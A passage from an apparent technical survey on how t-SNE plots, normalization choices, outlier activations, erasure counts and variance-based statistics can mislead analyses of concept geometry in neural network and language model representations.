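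This happens because adding a constant $C$ to every squared distance in the first formula multiplies each numerator and the denominator by the same factor, $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels. The affinities stay the same, and so does the set of plots that the algorithm can settle on. But a large $C$ makes all distances nearly equal, which brings the silhouette score close to zero. Bergam and colleagues prove that for any data set with a positive silhouette score, there is another with exactly the same possible plots and a score as close to zero as one likes.

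Bergam and colleagues demonstrated this on a well-known dataset of 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers. They built an artificial counterpart whose points were almost equally far apart, and its t-SNE plot was practically indistinguishable from that of the real cells. A plot of the first two principal components revealed the difference. Many researchers reduce their data with principal components before running t-SNE. This breaks the exact equivalence, but Bergam and colleagues still obtained similar plots from data with very different silhouette scores.

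A concept can still be easy to decode when its silhouette score is low. Adding $C$ to every squared distance is equivalent to adding one new coordinate for each point, equal to $\sqrt{C/2}$ for that point and zero for all others. The original coordinates are unchanged, so a classifier that uses only them separates the groups exactly as before. The theorem shows that a plot can't reveal how large a separation is relative to the other variation in the data, but the separation in the plot may still be real.

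The same property can be useful. In the running example, the 999 noise coordinates add about 2,000 to every squared distance, and t-SNE discards this common amount. Squared distances between classes are still larger than those within a class by 36 on average, although one point's squared distances to the others vary randomly by about 78. With 100 points per class and a perplexity of 30, roughly 70% of a point's affinity goes to its own class, compared with 50% when the concept is absent. The silhouette score for these data is only 0.009. Bergam and colleagues also found that t-SNE plots of two Gaussian clusters looked much the same whether the data had 250 dimensions or 4,000, and they acknowledge that the property may help filter out noise.

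Small differences in distance can determine the whole t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues prove that every plot t-SNE can produce can come from data whose points are almost equally far apart. Starting from 200 equidistant points, they changed the squared distances by at most 1% and obtained strikingly different plots. They chose these changes deliberately, and random noise is unlikely to produce a clear shape. But noise alone varies the squared distances in the running example by about 4%, so the details of a plot of high-dimensional data may reflect only noise.

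### Inserted points and outliers

Adding a single point can also hide real clusters in a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clear groups. When they added one point at the overall mean, the groups disappeared from the plot.

In high dimensions, a typical point's squared distance to the mean is about half its squared distance to any other point, so a point added at the mean becomes every other point's nearest neighbor. In the running example, with 100 points per class and a perplexity of 30, the added point would take up nearly half of each point's affinity. The algorithm would have to widen the Gaussian curves to keep the number of neighbors at 30, and about 55% of the remaining affinity would go to a point's own class, down from roughly 70%.

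Representations of real text are also vulnerable. Bergam and colleagues took the language model RoBERTa's representations of 2,225 news articles on five topics and added 220 points designed to connect the groups. This roughly halved the topics' silhouette score in the plot. A study would not include such points by accident, but the hubs that Nielsen and colleagues found in language models may blur plots in a similar way.

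Extreme outliers have little effect on a t-SNE plot, so the plot can't show them. The weights $p_{j|i}$ of a point add up to 1 no matter how far it is from the others, so every point has some affinity to others and the plot must keep it near them. Bergam and colleagues prove that, with many points, the gap between an outlier and the rest can't exceed about 3.3 times the diameter of the rest (or 3.3 units, if the diameter is below 1). In practice it seldom exceeded 0.2 times the diameter. When they plotted 5,050 card transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds with the other transactions, while principal components kept most of them apart. A t-SNE plot is a poor way to look for inputs that a network represents very differently from all others.

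### Missed clusters and false boundaries

t-SNE can also hide groups that are present. Yang and colleagues collected five large data sets, from spacecraft sensor readings to particle physics, in which near neighbors mostly belong to the same group. The plots showed a ball, a tangle or a multitude of small fragments, but none of the main groups. For the three smallest data sets, they varied the perplexity from 10 to 150, changed the heaviness of the tail and tried two other optimization algorithms. None of this revealed the groups.

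Another plotting method did display the groups, but Yang and colleagues found that its plots had a higher t-SNE divergence than the t-SNE plots without visible groups. Since t-SNE tries to minimize this divergence, poor optimization does not explain why the groups were missing from the t-SNE plots. Overlapping colors are therefore weak evidence that a concept is missing from a representation, and a low divergence is a poor reason to choose one plot over another.

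Liu, Ma and Zhong (2025), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, developed a way to find where a plot misleads. They freeze the finished plot, add one new point to the data and compute where its dot would land. In one test, they moved the new point along the line between the centers of two overlapping Gaussian clusters. Its dot stayed with one cluster until the point was close to the midpoint, then jumped to the other when the point moved another 1% of the way. The plot therefore shows a gap where the data have a gradual transition, and points that could belong to either cluster look as if they clearly belong to one.

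Their perturbation score measures how far a data point's dot moves in the plot when the data point moves moderately, so high scores mark these ambiguous cases. A second score measures sensitivity to tiny changes and detects small false clusters, which are common when the perplexity is too low. As the perplexity rises, the highest values of this score fall quickly and then level off. Liu and colleagues recommend choosing a perplexity near where these values level off, since a much larger one may merge real clusters.

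Liu and colleagues applied the perturbation score to ResNet-18, trained on small photographs from ten classes. When they added pictures of textures, which belong to none of these classes, t-SNE placed some of them inside compact clusters such as deer and trucks. The score distinguished these textures from the clusters' real members with an average accuracy measure of 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method assumes that adding one point barely moves the other dots. Liu and colleagues tested this by deleting points from four data sets, and the remaining dots moved by only about 3% to 7% of the plot's scale. The point that Bergam and colleagues inserted at the mean violates the assumption, but ordinary data points seem to satisfy it.

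### The dispute in single-cell biology

Biologists use t-SNE and a similar method, UMAP, to plot individual cells by the activity of thousands of genes, with each dot colored by cell type. They have debated these plots more thoroughly than AI researchers have. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) argue that the distortions make such plots counterproductive even for exploring data.

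On average, fewer than about 14 of a cell's 30 nearest neighbors in the plot were also among its 30 nearest neighbors in the original data. When cell types were ranked by their distance from one another, the rankings in the plot had a correlation of at most 0.4 with the original ones. Within groups of cells, the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance grew by a factor of 4 to 200. Changing the perplexity from 5 to 50 made some cell populations appear to exist under one experimental condition but not the other.

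To show how arbitrary t-SNE and UMAP plots are, Chari and Pachter trained a neural network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant. The elephant plot preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type about as well as the t-SNE and UMAP plots did.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced this result but objected that both measures concern distances, which t-SNE isn't designed to preserve. They instead measured how often a dot's ten nearest neighbors in the plot share its cell type. This was above 90% for t-SNE and UMAP in all three data sets, and below 62% for the elephant and for a plot of two principal components. The silhouette score of the cell types was also more than 0.3 higher with t-SNE and UMAP than with the other two.

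Lause and colleagues agree that a plot loses most of a cell's exact neighbors, and they advise against using the plots for quantitative analysis. They found that a plot kept between 15% and 40% of those neighbors, but that other cells of the same type usually replaced the lost ones. Keeping cells of the same type together matters more than preserving exact distances when judging whether groups separate, so the elephant is not a fair equivalent of a t-SNE plot.

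Researchers still disagree about whether the plot loses information about cell types. Chari and Pachter predicted each cell's label from its 50 nearest neighbors and were consistently less accurate in the plot than in higher dimensions. Lause and colleagues used ten neighbors and partly different data, and found similar or higher accuracy in the plot. They also found much higher silhouette scores in the plot than in the original data, and concluded that the original distances are too noisy to be worth preserving. Bergam and colleagues observed the same kind of increase and called it exaggeration. Researchers could test which description is right by measuring a classifier's accuracy on new cells, but not by comparing silhouette scores.

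The cell-type labels are also a problem because biologists derived them by clustering the same data. Chari and Pachter point out that common software passes the same list of neighbors to the clustering and plotting algorithms, so a plot that agrees with the clusters does not independently confirm them. Lause and colleagues responded by simulating cells with known types, and t-SNE again separated the types while the elephant-shaped plot did not. Researchers who study neural networks face the same circularity if they cluster activations, name the clusters as concepts, and then present a t-SNE plot as confirmation.

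### Plots of concepts in language models

*Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (Chytas and Singh, 2026) proposes that the layers of a language model draw prompts about the same concept toward one region, called an attractor. The paper's first figure is a t-SNE plot of 28 prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, seven each about *The Lord of the Rings*, Narnia, *Star Wars* and *Harry Potter*. The prompts form four clusters.

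This is reasonable evidence that the four groups differ in this sample. t-SNE doesn't use the group labels, and if they were meaningless, a prompt's nearest neighbor would come from its own group only 22% of the time. But 28 prompts are very few for this method. Each prompt has only six others in its group, so any perplexity above 6 makes t-SNE count prompts from other groups as neighbors. The usual default of 30 is impossible because each prompt has only 27 neighbors. The gaps between the clusters also don't measure how strongly the model separates the four fictional worlds.

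For each family of concepts, Chytas and Singh choose the layer that maximizes a formal criterion, the average distance between the concepts' mean representations minus the average distance of prompts from their own concept's mean. They add that the choice is "quite clear" from t-SNE and distance plots alone. But t-SNE is poorly suited to choosing a layer, because two layers with very different separation scores can produce the same plot. t-SNE adjusts its widths separately for each layer, and adding the same amount to every squared distance doesn't change the plot. The formal criterion measures distances in the original space, but it has the weaknesses of other distance measures. Testing a probe on new prompts at every layer would show where the concept is easiest to decode.

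They also describe a fractal-like structure in plots of arithmetic prompts, where clusters of prompts with the same number of digits contain smaller clusters for addition and subtraction. The small clusters match known properties of the prompts, so they are probably not artifacts. The nesting is less certain because it depends on which clusters lie close together, and t-SNE doesn't reliably preserve that. Distances between group averages in the original space would be a better test of the nesting.

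When Chytas and Singh combined English sentences from two sources, the sentences formed two clusters in the plot instead of one, which they attribute to a difference in style. A researcher who had computed only the average distance between English and another language could have missed this. Plots can reveal mixed sources, duplicates, labeling mistakes and unexpected subgroups, all of which a researcher can then check directly.

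The strongest evidence that these averages affect the model's behavior comes from an intervention that doesn't rely on any plot. Chytas and Singh averaged the representations of toxic sentences at layer 16 and subtracted this vector while the model generated text, which lowered a toxicity score from 71.6 to 37.7.

### What to report with a plot

Readers of a t-SNE plot need to know the perplexity and how the researchers chose it, and preferably to see plots at several values. *J-PLUS* (2026), a study of astronomical objects, tuned the perplexity so that objects of the same known class would group together. After such tuning, the grouping is no longer evidence that the classes are separate. The astronomers had an independent check because they could inspect each object's light spectrum, but researchers who tune a plot of activations until the concepts separate usually have no such check.

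The starting positions and random seed should be reported too. Starting from principal components makes the layout reproducible, as *Optimal Transport Meets t-SNE* found, but a reproducible layout can still be wrong. Showing every run is better than choosing one. *Interpreting the Role of Visemes in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (2025), which studies how a speech model represents lip shapes, carefully reports its settings, but it also describes running t-SNE three times and keeping plots that have low divergence, preserve neighbors well and are "visually appealing". The last criterion favors plots with clear clusters, whether or not the data have them.

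A plot of unstructured data shows what the method produces by chance. Zhang, Gilbert and Steinerberger (2022), in *May the force be with you*, tested a procedure for sharpening t-SNE plots this way. The procedure had split images of just two handwritten digits into more than ten groups. It produced artifacts when they applied it to a single Gaussian cloud, which has no groups, so some of the digit groups may be artifacts too.

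The null model has to remove the structure being tested. Shuffling the labels changes only the colors of the dots, so it tests whether the colors match the clusters, not whether the clusters are real. Shuffling each activation separately across inputs would not remove the clusters in the running example, because the values of the first coordinate would still form two groups. Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance as the representations are a better choice, because they keep the spectrum and contain no clusters.

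A claim about concept separation needs a score computed in the original space. Probe accuracy on new inputs is a better choice than the silhouette score. In the running example, the silhouette score would wrongly suggest that two clear clusters in a t-SNE plot were an artifact of the plot.

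## How normalization changes the results

Even when researchers compute a score in the original space, they usually recenter or rescale the activations first. This can change the score far more than removing the concept would.

### The usual operations

- Subtracting the mean, or centering, shifts the cloud so that its average lies at the origin.
- Multiplying by a constant enlarges or shrinks the whole cloud.
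- Scaling to unit length divides each vector by its own length, which puts every point on a sphere.
- Standardizing subtracts the mean of each coordinate and divides by that coordinate's standard deviation.
- Whitening multiplies the centered vectors by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix. Every direction then has variance 1.
- A general invertible linear map replaces $h$ with $Ah$, where $A$ is any matrix with an inverse. It can rotate, stretch and shear the cloud.

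All of these except scaling to unit length are reversible, so they lose no information. For any invertible matrix $A$, a linear classifier with weights $w$ on $h$ gives the same scores as one with weights $A^{-\top}w$ on $Ah$, so the best linear accuracy stays the same. Scaling to unit length can make two classes impossible to separate. If one class lies at (1, 0) and the other at (3, 0), both end up at (1, 0).

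| Statistic | Subtract the mean | Multiply by a constant | Scale to unit length | Standardize, whiten or apply another linear map | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear accuracy | Same | Same | Can change | Same | New weights compensate for any invertible map |
| Mahalanobis distance | Same | Same | Changes | Same | The covariance changes along with the means |
| Effective rank, participation ratio | Same | Same | Change | Change | They depend on ratios of variances |
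| Separability ratio, silhouette score | Same | Same | Change | Change | They depend on ratios of distances |
| t-SNE plot | Same | Same | Changes | Changes | The Gaussian widths grow with the cloud |
| Hausdorff and centroid distance | Same | Change | Change | Change | They are in the units of the activations |
| Coding rate and its reduction | Change | Change | Change | Change | The origin and the precision are fixed |
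| Average cosine | Changes | Same | Same | Changes | Angles are measured from the origin |

The separability ratio and silhouette score here use Euclidean distance. Rotations are also linear maps, but they leave every row unchanged because they preserve all lengths and angles. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, similarly classify common statistics by the largest family of maps that leaves each one unchanged. Rotation and uniform scaling don't change effective rank or the participation ratio, but stretching some directions more than others can. Any invertible linear map preserves the exact rank of a matrix, but exact rank is of little use for noisy data because it is nearly always as large as the sample allows.

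When Zhang and colleagues scaled up two groups uniformly, the Hausdorff, Chamfer and Wasserstein distances between them all grew, although the groups overlapped as much as before. Dividing the distances by the size of the cloud would correct for this, but they point out that there is no standard measure of size. Dividing by the largest distance makes the result more sensitive to outliers, and dividing by a variance can make it unclear whether a change came from the groups or from the normalization.

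### The running example, rescaled

The next table shows the results of applying three of the operations to the running example. Whitening would give the same results as standardizing, because the coordinates are uncorrelated.

| Measure | Original | Standardized | One noise coordinate × 100 | Every coordinate × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear accuracy | 99.87% | 99.87% | 99.87% | 99.87% |
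| Participation ratio | 926 | 1,000 | 1.2 | 926 |
| Effective rank, from eigenvalues | 986 | 1,000 | 2.6 | 986 |
| Effective rank, from singular values | 998.5 | 1,000 | 722 | 998.5 |
| Separability ratio | 1.009 | 1.0009 | 1.002 | 1.009 |
| Centroid distance | 6 | 1.9 | 6 | 60 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Coding rate (nats) | 2,309 | 2,308 | 2,313 | 4,606 |

Multiplying one uninformative coordinate by 100 gives it a variance of 10,000, which is 91% of the new total. The participation ratio falls from 926 to 1.2, but the best classifier's accuracy doesn't change. The two versions of effective rank now differ by a factor of nearly 300, because squaring the singular values gives the large coordinate a much larger share of the total.

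Standardizing shrinks the informative coordinate, the only one with a variance above 1. The separability ratio's distance from 1 falls to a tenth of what it was, and the participation ratio rises to 1,000, the value it has when the concept is absent. Whitening makes all the variances equal in any data set, so an effective rank computed afterward shows only how many dimensions there were. A linear map can also exaggerate separation. Multiplying the first coordinate by a very large number raises the separability ratio to about 5.3.

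Whitening a small sample can make geometric statistics uninformative. If a researcher whitens 200 points in 1,000 dimensions within the 199 directions they span, every pair of points is exactly the same distance apart. The separability ratio is then 1 and the silhouette score is 0, whatever the network has learned. Kornblith and others, cited by Yao and colleagues, showed more generally that when a layer has at least as many activations as inputs, a similarity measure that is unaffected by any invertible linear map generally cannot distinguish one network's representations from another's.

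Rescaling the coordinates doesn't change the best linear accuracy on the whole population, but it can change the accuracy of a probe trained on a sample. In the running example, with 100 training examples per class, multiplying the noise coordinate by 100 lowers the accuracy of the simple probe based on class averages from 99.2% to about 52%, because chance differences in that coordinate outweigh everything else. Standardizing instead lowers it to about 65%. Probes that penalize large weights are also sensitive to scale, since a coordinate with smaller values needs a larger weight to have the same effect. Researchers should therefore try more than one scaling, and tune the penalty separately for each, before concluding that a concept is hard to decode.

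The coding rate reduction depends on both the scale of the features and the location of the origin. In the two-dimensional example with one point per class at right angles, multiplying all features by 10 raises the reduction from 0.511 to 2.65 nats. This has the same effect as raising $a$ from 8 to 800 in the formula Zhou and colleagues give for the maximum. Every further factor of 10 adds about 2.3 nats. Fixing every vector's length at 1 removes this dependence on scale. But centering the same two points moves them from (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which are opposite each other across the origin, so the reduction falls to zero.

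### Outlier coordinates in transformers

Trained transformers have coordinates 100 times larger than the rest. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) studied them in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, four language models with 768 activations per token. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, so each term is that coordinate's contribution. In layer 11 of XLNet, the average cosine between random tokens was 0.98, and a single coordinate contributed more than 99% of it. In layer 11 of BERT, the similarities computed without one coordinate explained less than 5% of the variation in the original similarities.

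Timkey and van Schijndel set each coordinate to zero and measured how much the models' predictions changed. The coordinates that dominated cosine similarity did not have a correspondingly large effect on the predictions, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT's last layer. These coordinates correlated strongly with a token's position and with punctuation. Standardizing the coordinates made cosine similarity agree better with people's judgments of which words are similar.

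Standardizing helped there because it reduced the influence of high-variance coordinates, which held position and punctuation. It hurt in the running example because the high-variance coordinates held the concept. Whether to standardize depends on what these coordinates contain, which researchers can only learn by inspecting them.

The largest activations differ greatly in size between newer models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the largest in Llama-3-8B and an OLMo model were only 30 to 40. In the layers with very large activations, one or two principal components explained 50% to 90% of the variance. Models without such activations needed hundreds of components. As the paper notes, the low dimension occurs together with the outliers, so comparing the dimension of two such models may mostly compare their largest activations.

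The outliers tend to occur on particular tokens, especially the marker at the beginning of a text. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) proved that one such token, if its vector is long enough, makes a single singular value dominate the spectrum of a text. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of the others. The largest squared singular value is at least $M$, so its share of the total is at least $M/(M+R)$. If a text has 1,000 tokens and the first token's vector is 1,000 times as long as each of the others, this share is at least 99.9%. By their bound on the entropy, the effective rank then can't exceed about 1.02, whatever the directions of the other 999 vectors.

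To test whether the outlier causes the low effective rank, researchers deleted the contribution that creates it in the first layer of Llama-3-8B. The entropy of the spectrum, which is the logarithm of effective rank, then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02. The researchers interpret the drop as a phase in which the model compresses information. But one huge vector would produce this drop by itself, so a low effective rank in these layers is not evidence that the model has compressed the other tokens. Leaving out the outlier token or scaling every vector to unit length solves the problem. Centering doesn't, because the long vector is still far from the mean.

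Researchers handle such vectors differently. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) excludes activations whose length is more than five standard deviations from the mean. In a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, it finds that the effective rank of the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output) is around 90% of the number of dimensions. Including or excluding a few extreme vectors could alone explain a gap this large, although the two studies also sampled tokens differently.

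Outliers may be difficult to prevent by changing a model's design. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave small transformers a separate, protected channel for their answers, and the models formed the same kind of outlier inside it. Pressure to keep that channel sparse made the outlier larger.

### A shared mean vector

Many clouds of activations also lie far from the origin. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averaged the representations of each vocabulary item and then took the mean of these averages. The length of this overall mean grew from 35 to 379 across the layers of GPT-2 and from 25 to 424 across those of Gemma-2. In GPT-2's last layer, the distance from the overall mean to a typical item's average was only 0.3 times the overall mean's length.

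Uncentered vectors of this kind all point in roughly the same direction. This is why shifting the running example by 100 along one coordinate sharply lowered its dispersion (the average cosine distance) without bringing the points closer together. The size of the offset also varies between models. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared the input vectors for vocabulary items in six large models and found that GPT-OSS-120B's were about 60 times as anisotropic (unevenly spread over directions) as the next model's. Uncentered cosines from different models are therefore hard to compare.

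A shared mean also makes cosine similarity depend on the length of a text. Suppose each token's vector is a shared mean $\mu$ plus independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ coordinates. Averaging over tokens keeps the mean and shrinks the noise. From the model in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026), the typical cosine between two unrelated texts of $m$ and $n$ tokens is about

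$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+c/m)(1+c/n)}},\qquad c=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}$$

With $c = 1$, two single tokens have a cosine of 0.5, which is realistic for many models. Two 100-token texts with nothing in common have a cosine of 0.99.

Ponde and colleagues averaged over tokens and used cosine distance in their study of hate speech. In this model, two groups of texts that differ only in length, 10 tokens against 40, would have a separability ratio of about 1.010. They found a ratio of 1.012 for hateful against other tweets, which might therefore reflect a difference in length. Matching the groups by length, or centering before computing cosines, would rule out this explanation.

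Centering vectors before scaling them to unit length can change the results. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) takes dot products between the output vectors for vocabulary items and a fixed vector from a model's final normalization layer. Scaling the output vectors without centering them made the dot products nearly uncorrelated with their original values. Centering the vectors first kept the correlation strong.

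### Erasure counts

Some researchers estimate how many directions a network uses for a concept by erasing them. They train a linear probe, remove its direction from the representations, train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until a probe fails. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) showed that a change of coordinates that preserves all the information can alter this count.

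Their simplest example has two independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, $S$ and $N$, and a label that is the sign of $S$. If the representation is $(S, N)$, the first probe uses $S$. Removing $S$ leaves only $N$, which is independent of the label, so the count is one.

If the representation is sheared to $(S+N, N)$, the first probe has weights proportional to $(1, -1)$, because subtracting the second coordinate from the first recovers $S$ exactly. Removing this direction leaves only the component along $(1, 1)$, which is proportional to $S+2N$. A second probe can still predict the label from this component with about 65% accuracy. Removing its direction leaves nothing, so the count is two. But one edit would have been enough, since setting the first coordinate to zero leaves only $N$.

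The procedure misses that edit because it removes a direction by orthogonal projection, and a shear does not preserve right angles. Interventions that remove a probe's direction this way also depend on the coordinates. Before the shear, the probe's weights and the difference between the class averages both pointed along $(1, 0)$. After the shear, the difference still points along $(1, 0)$, but the weights point along $(1, -1)$, so adding the weights to a sheared representation would change $N$ as well as $S$.

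Jin and colleagues also repeated a procedure from a study of video models, which removes two directions per round. They used a four-dimensional representation of an angle, with 4,000 examples. Without a shear, the procedure stopped after one round in all 20 runs. With a shear of the same strength as above, it ran for an average of 5.75 rounds, even with a limit of eight. Counting two directions per round would give more than 11 directions in a four-dimensional space.

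The effect also appeared when the concept of a hand touching an object was erased from V-JEPA2, a video model. After ten erasures, a probe scored 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.79 when, before the erasures, linear maps stretched some directions ten times as much as others and the coordinates were standardized again. Standardizing is therefore not enough to prevent stretching from changing the result. Twenty random rotations gave the same results as the original coordinates.

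The count stays the same if the definition of a right angle changes together with the coordinates. Defining angles with the data's covariance matrix meets this condition, and in V-JEPA2 it gave the same result for every map that Jin and colleagues tried. They stress that this does not make covariance the correct geometry for concepts, because other definitions also keep the count the same. The count is no longer guaranteed to stay the same under common adjustments that stabilize the covariance estimate in small samples.

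### Are any coordinates privileged?

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, argues that a network's function does not single out one set of coordinates that researchers could use while ignoring the alternatives. Cain multiplied the last hidden layer of two small image classifiers by an invertible matrix and multiplied the next layer's weights by the inverse. All predictions stayed the same, but in a network that reads handwritten digits, the cosines between images changed by 0.13 on average, and so did some of each image's ten nearest neighbors. Cain puts the change in neighbors at about 28%, but the reported overlap of 0.72 is the number of shared neighbors divided by the number of distinct images in the two lists combined, which means that about 16% of each image's neighbors were replaced.

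In standard transformer attention, each token has a query vector and a key vector, and these affect the output only through the dot products between queries and keys. Yao and colleagues point out that multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose leaves every dot product unchanged. This can change the cosine between two keys, so that cosine depends on how the weights are written and is not determined by the function the model computes. The transformation does not affect the residual stream, so this particular objection does not apply to cosines there.

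One reply is that training produces one specific set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about that network. Yao and colleagues accept this but add that researchers who want to make claims beyond that network must show that the geometry is stable across training runs.

In 2024, Kiho Park and colleagues proposed a principled way to choose coordinates, called the causal inner product. A language model's probability for the next token $y$ after a context $x$ is proportional to $\exp(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y))$, where $\lambda(x)$ is the final representation of the context and $\gamma(y)$ is the output vector for the token. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that replacing $\gamma(y)$ with $A(\gamma(y)-\gamma_0)$ and $\lambda(x)$ with $A^{-\top}\lambda(x)$ leaves the probabilities unchanged for any invertible $A$ and any constant vector $\gamma_0$.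 Park and colleagues use this freedom to choose an $A$ that puts concepts at right angles if they can vary independently, such as a word's language and its grammatical gender. In practice, they do this by whitening the output vectors. The direction that measures a concept is then the same as the direction that changes it, unlike in the sheared example.

The justification for this choice applies directly only to the final layer and to concepts that pairs of single tokens can express. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* notes that it is unclear how to define truthfulness with such pairs, and argues that the right angles appear almost everywhere, even where they should not.

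Another proposal is to let the later layers set the scale, so that a change in a representation counts as large if it changes the output a lot. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, measures the change in output by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after a small change $\delta$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_h\,\|\,p_{h+\delta})\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top G_h\,\delta$$

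The matrix $G_h$, called the pullback Fisher metric, can be computed from the network without making the change. In 99 tests on 11 models, the actual divergence was between 0.95 and 1.22 times the predicted value. The distance does not depend on the coordinates, because $G_h$ changes with them.

Suppose the network in the running example gives class A the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-x_1})$, where $x_1$ is the first coordinate. $G_h$ is then $p(1-p)$ for that coordinate and zero for the other 999, so rescaling the noise in those coordinates has no effect. If the network used the second coordinate instead, moving from one class average to the other would have zero length, although a linear probe could still tell the classes apart with 99.87% accuracy. The metric therefore depends on what the network uses rather than on what a probe can decode. It also varies from point to point. In the first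 network, $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at the boundary between the classes and 0.045 at a class average, so no single rescaling of the cloud can reproduce the metric. Picozzi's version is based only on the next token, so it misses information that the model will use later in the text.

Picozzi also compared ten models by how they rank the distances between the same contexts. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.88 when based on output probabilities and 0.62 when based on activations in the middle layers. Some of this difference is expected, because training pushes all the models' outputs toward the same text but does not directly push their activations toward a shared target.

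When the question is whether two probes measure the same thing, the data can supply the scale. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares probes for truthfulness from different domains by a cosine weighted with the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test data:

$$\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\, w_B}}$$

The Mahalanobis cosine similarity between two probes equals the correlation between their scores on the data used for normalization, so no linear map can change it. It explained 98% of the variation in how well probes worked in other domains, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) points out that the method needs a reference probe trained on labeled data from the new domain. A probe that scores nearly the same as the reference will naturally do well there, which makes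 the result less surprising.

### Choosing and reporting a normalization

The choice of normalization should depend on the claim. If the claim is that a concept is decodable, the scaling can be tuned on the training data like any other probe setting. Claims about distances or angles require a reason why these matter in the chosen coordinates. One good reason is that the next layer uses the vectors in that form. For example, many transformers rescale each vector before a layer receives it, which is a reason to measure the vectors after rescaling.

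Researchers should estimate means and scales from all classes together. Centering each class separately in the running example would make the two classes identical and reduce the best possible accuracy to 50%. Researchers should also normalize all the layers and models they compare in the same way, and report the exact formula, the order of the steps, and the location in the network. The location matters because queries, keys and the residual stream permit different changes of coordinates.

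Most problems with outliers would show up in two more numbers, the largest share of the variance in any one coordinate and the largest share of the total squared length in any one token. If either is high, papers should report the statistic with and without the outlier. For erasure counts, Jin and colleagues also ask for the definition of angles, the probe's loss and penalty, the covariance estimate and the stopping rule.

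A researcher can compute the statistic on raw, centered and standardized activations, and again after randomly stretching the coordinates. Choosing the main version before seeing the results prevents the researcher from picking the most favorable one. If a ranking of layers or models reverses under another reasonable version, the paper should report the reversal and limit its claim to the coordinates in which the ranking holds.

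## Representation geometry and what the network computes

A geometric statistic may reveal little about what a network computes, even if it is measured without error and in coordinates that everyone accepts. Effective rank, the participation ratio, the separability ratio and plots of principal components all give more weight to directions with more variance, so researchers who use them to study concepts assume that variance indicates importance. They can test this assumption by training a network on properties whose importance they control.

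### An easy feature and a hard one

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to compute two features of a list of 32 binary digits. The easy feature is the value of one digit. The hard feature is whether the sum of four other digits is odd, which no single digit helps predict. The features are independent and each has its own output, so neither matters more than the other. After training, the networks computed both features correctly on every new input.

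The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained. For a feature present in half of the inputs, this share is

$$R^2=\frac{\lVert\mu_1-\mu_0\rVert^2/4}{\text{total variance}}$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average representations of inputs with and without the feature. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen and colleagues put the shares at over 50% for the easy feature and around 5% for the hard one. Other measures would show the same gap. Cross-Fusion Distance equals $-\log(1-R^2)$, so it would be about 0.69 for the easy feature and 0.05 for the hard one.

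In a plot of the first two principal components, the inputs formed two clusters that matched the easy feature, and the hard feature had no visible effect. When the researchers kept only these two components, the network's accuracy on the easy feature was perfect, but its accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until they kept at least four components. Training on additional easy features pushed the hard feature into even later components. t-SNE did somewhat better when there was only one easy feature, but it also failed to show the hard feature when there were enough easy ones.

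Counts of dimensions would also miss the hard feature. Suppose the easy feature takes up 50% of the variance, the hard feature 5%, and 45 other directions 1% each. The participation ratio, one such count, is then 3.9. Deleting the hard feature lowers it only to 3.5, although the network can no longer do half of its task. Deleting the easy feature instead does equal damage but raises the ratio to 36.

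The low-variance representation of the hard feature affected the output. Lampinen and colleagues could reverse the network's answers about one feature by adding or subtracting a multiple of that feature's $\mu_1-\mu_0$. Its answers about the other feature stayed the same unless the change was extremely large. Reversing the hard feature took a smaller change, as expected, because a tenfold difference in variance puts its averages about three times closer together than the other feature's.

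In this experiment, a linear probe could predict the easy feature with at least 98% accuracy from the last hidden layer of an untrained network. A high probe score for this feature is therefore not evidence that a trained network learned to compute it.

### Why the hard feature has less variance

One cause is the order of learning. Networks learn the easy feature almost immediately, and features learned earlier tend to end up with more variance. Training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

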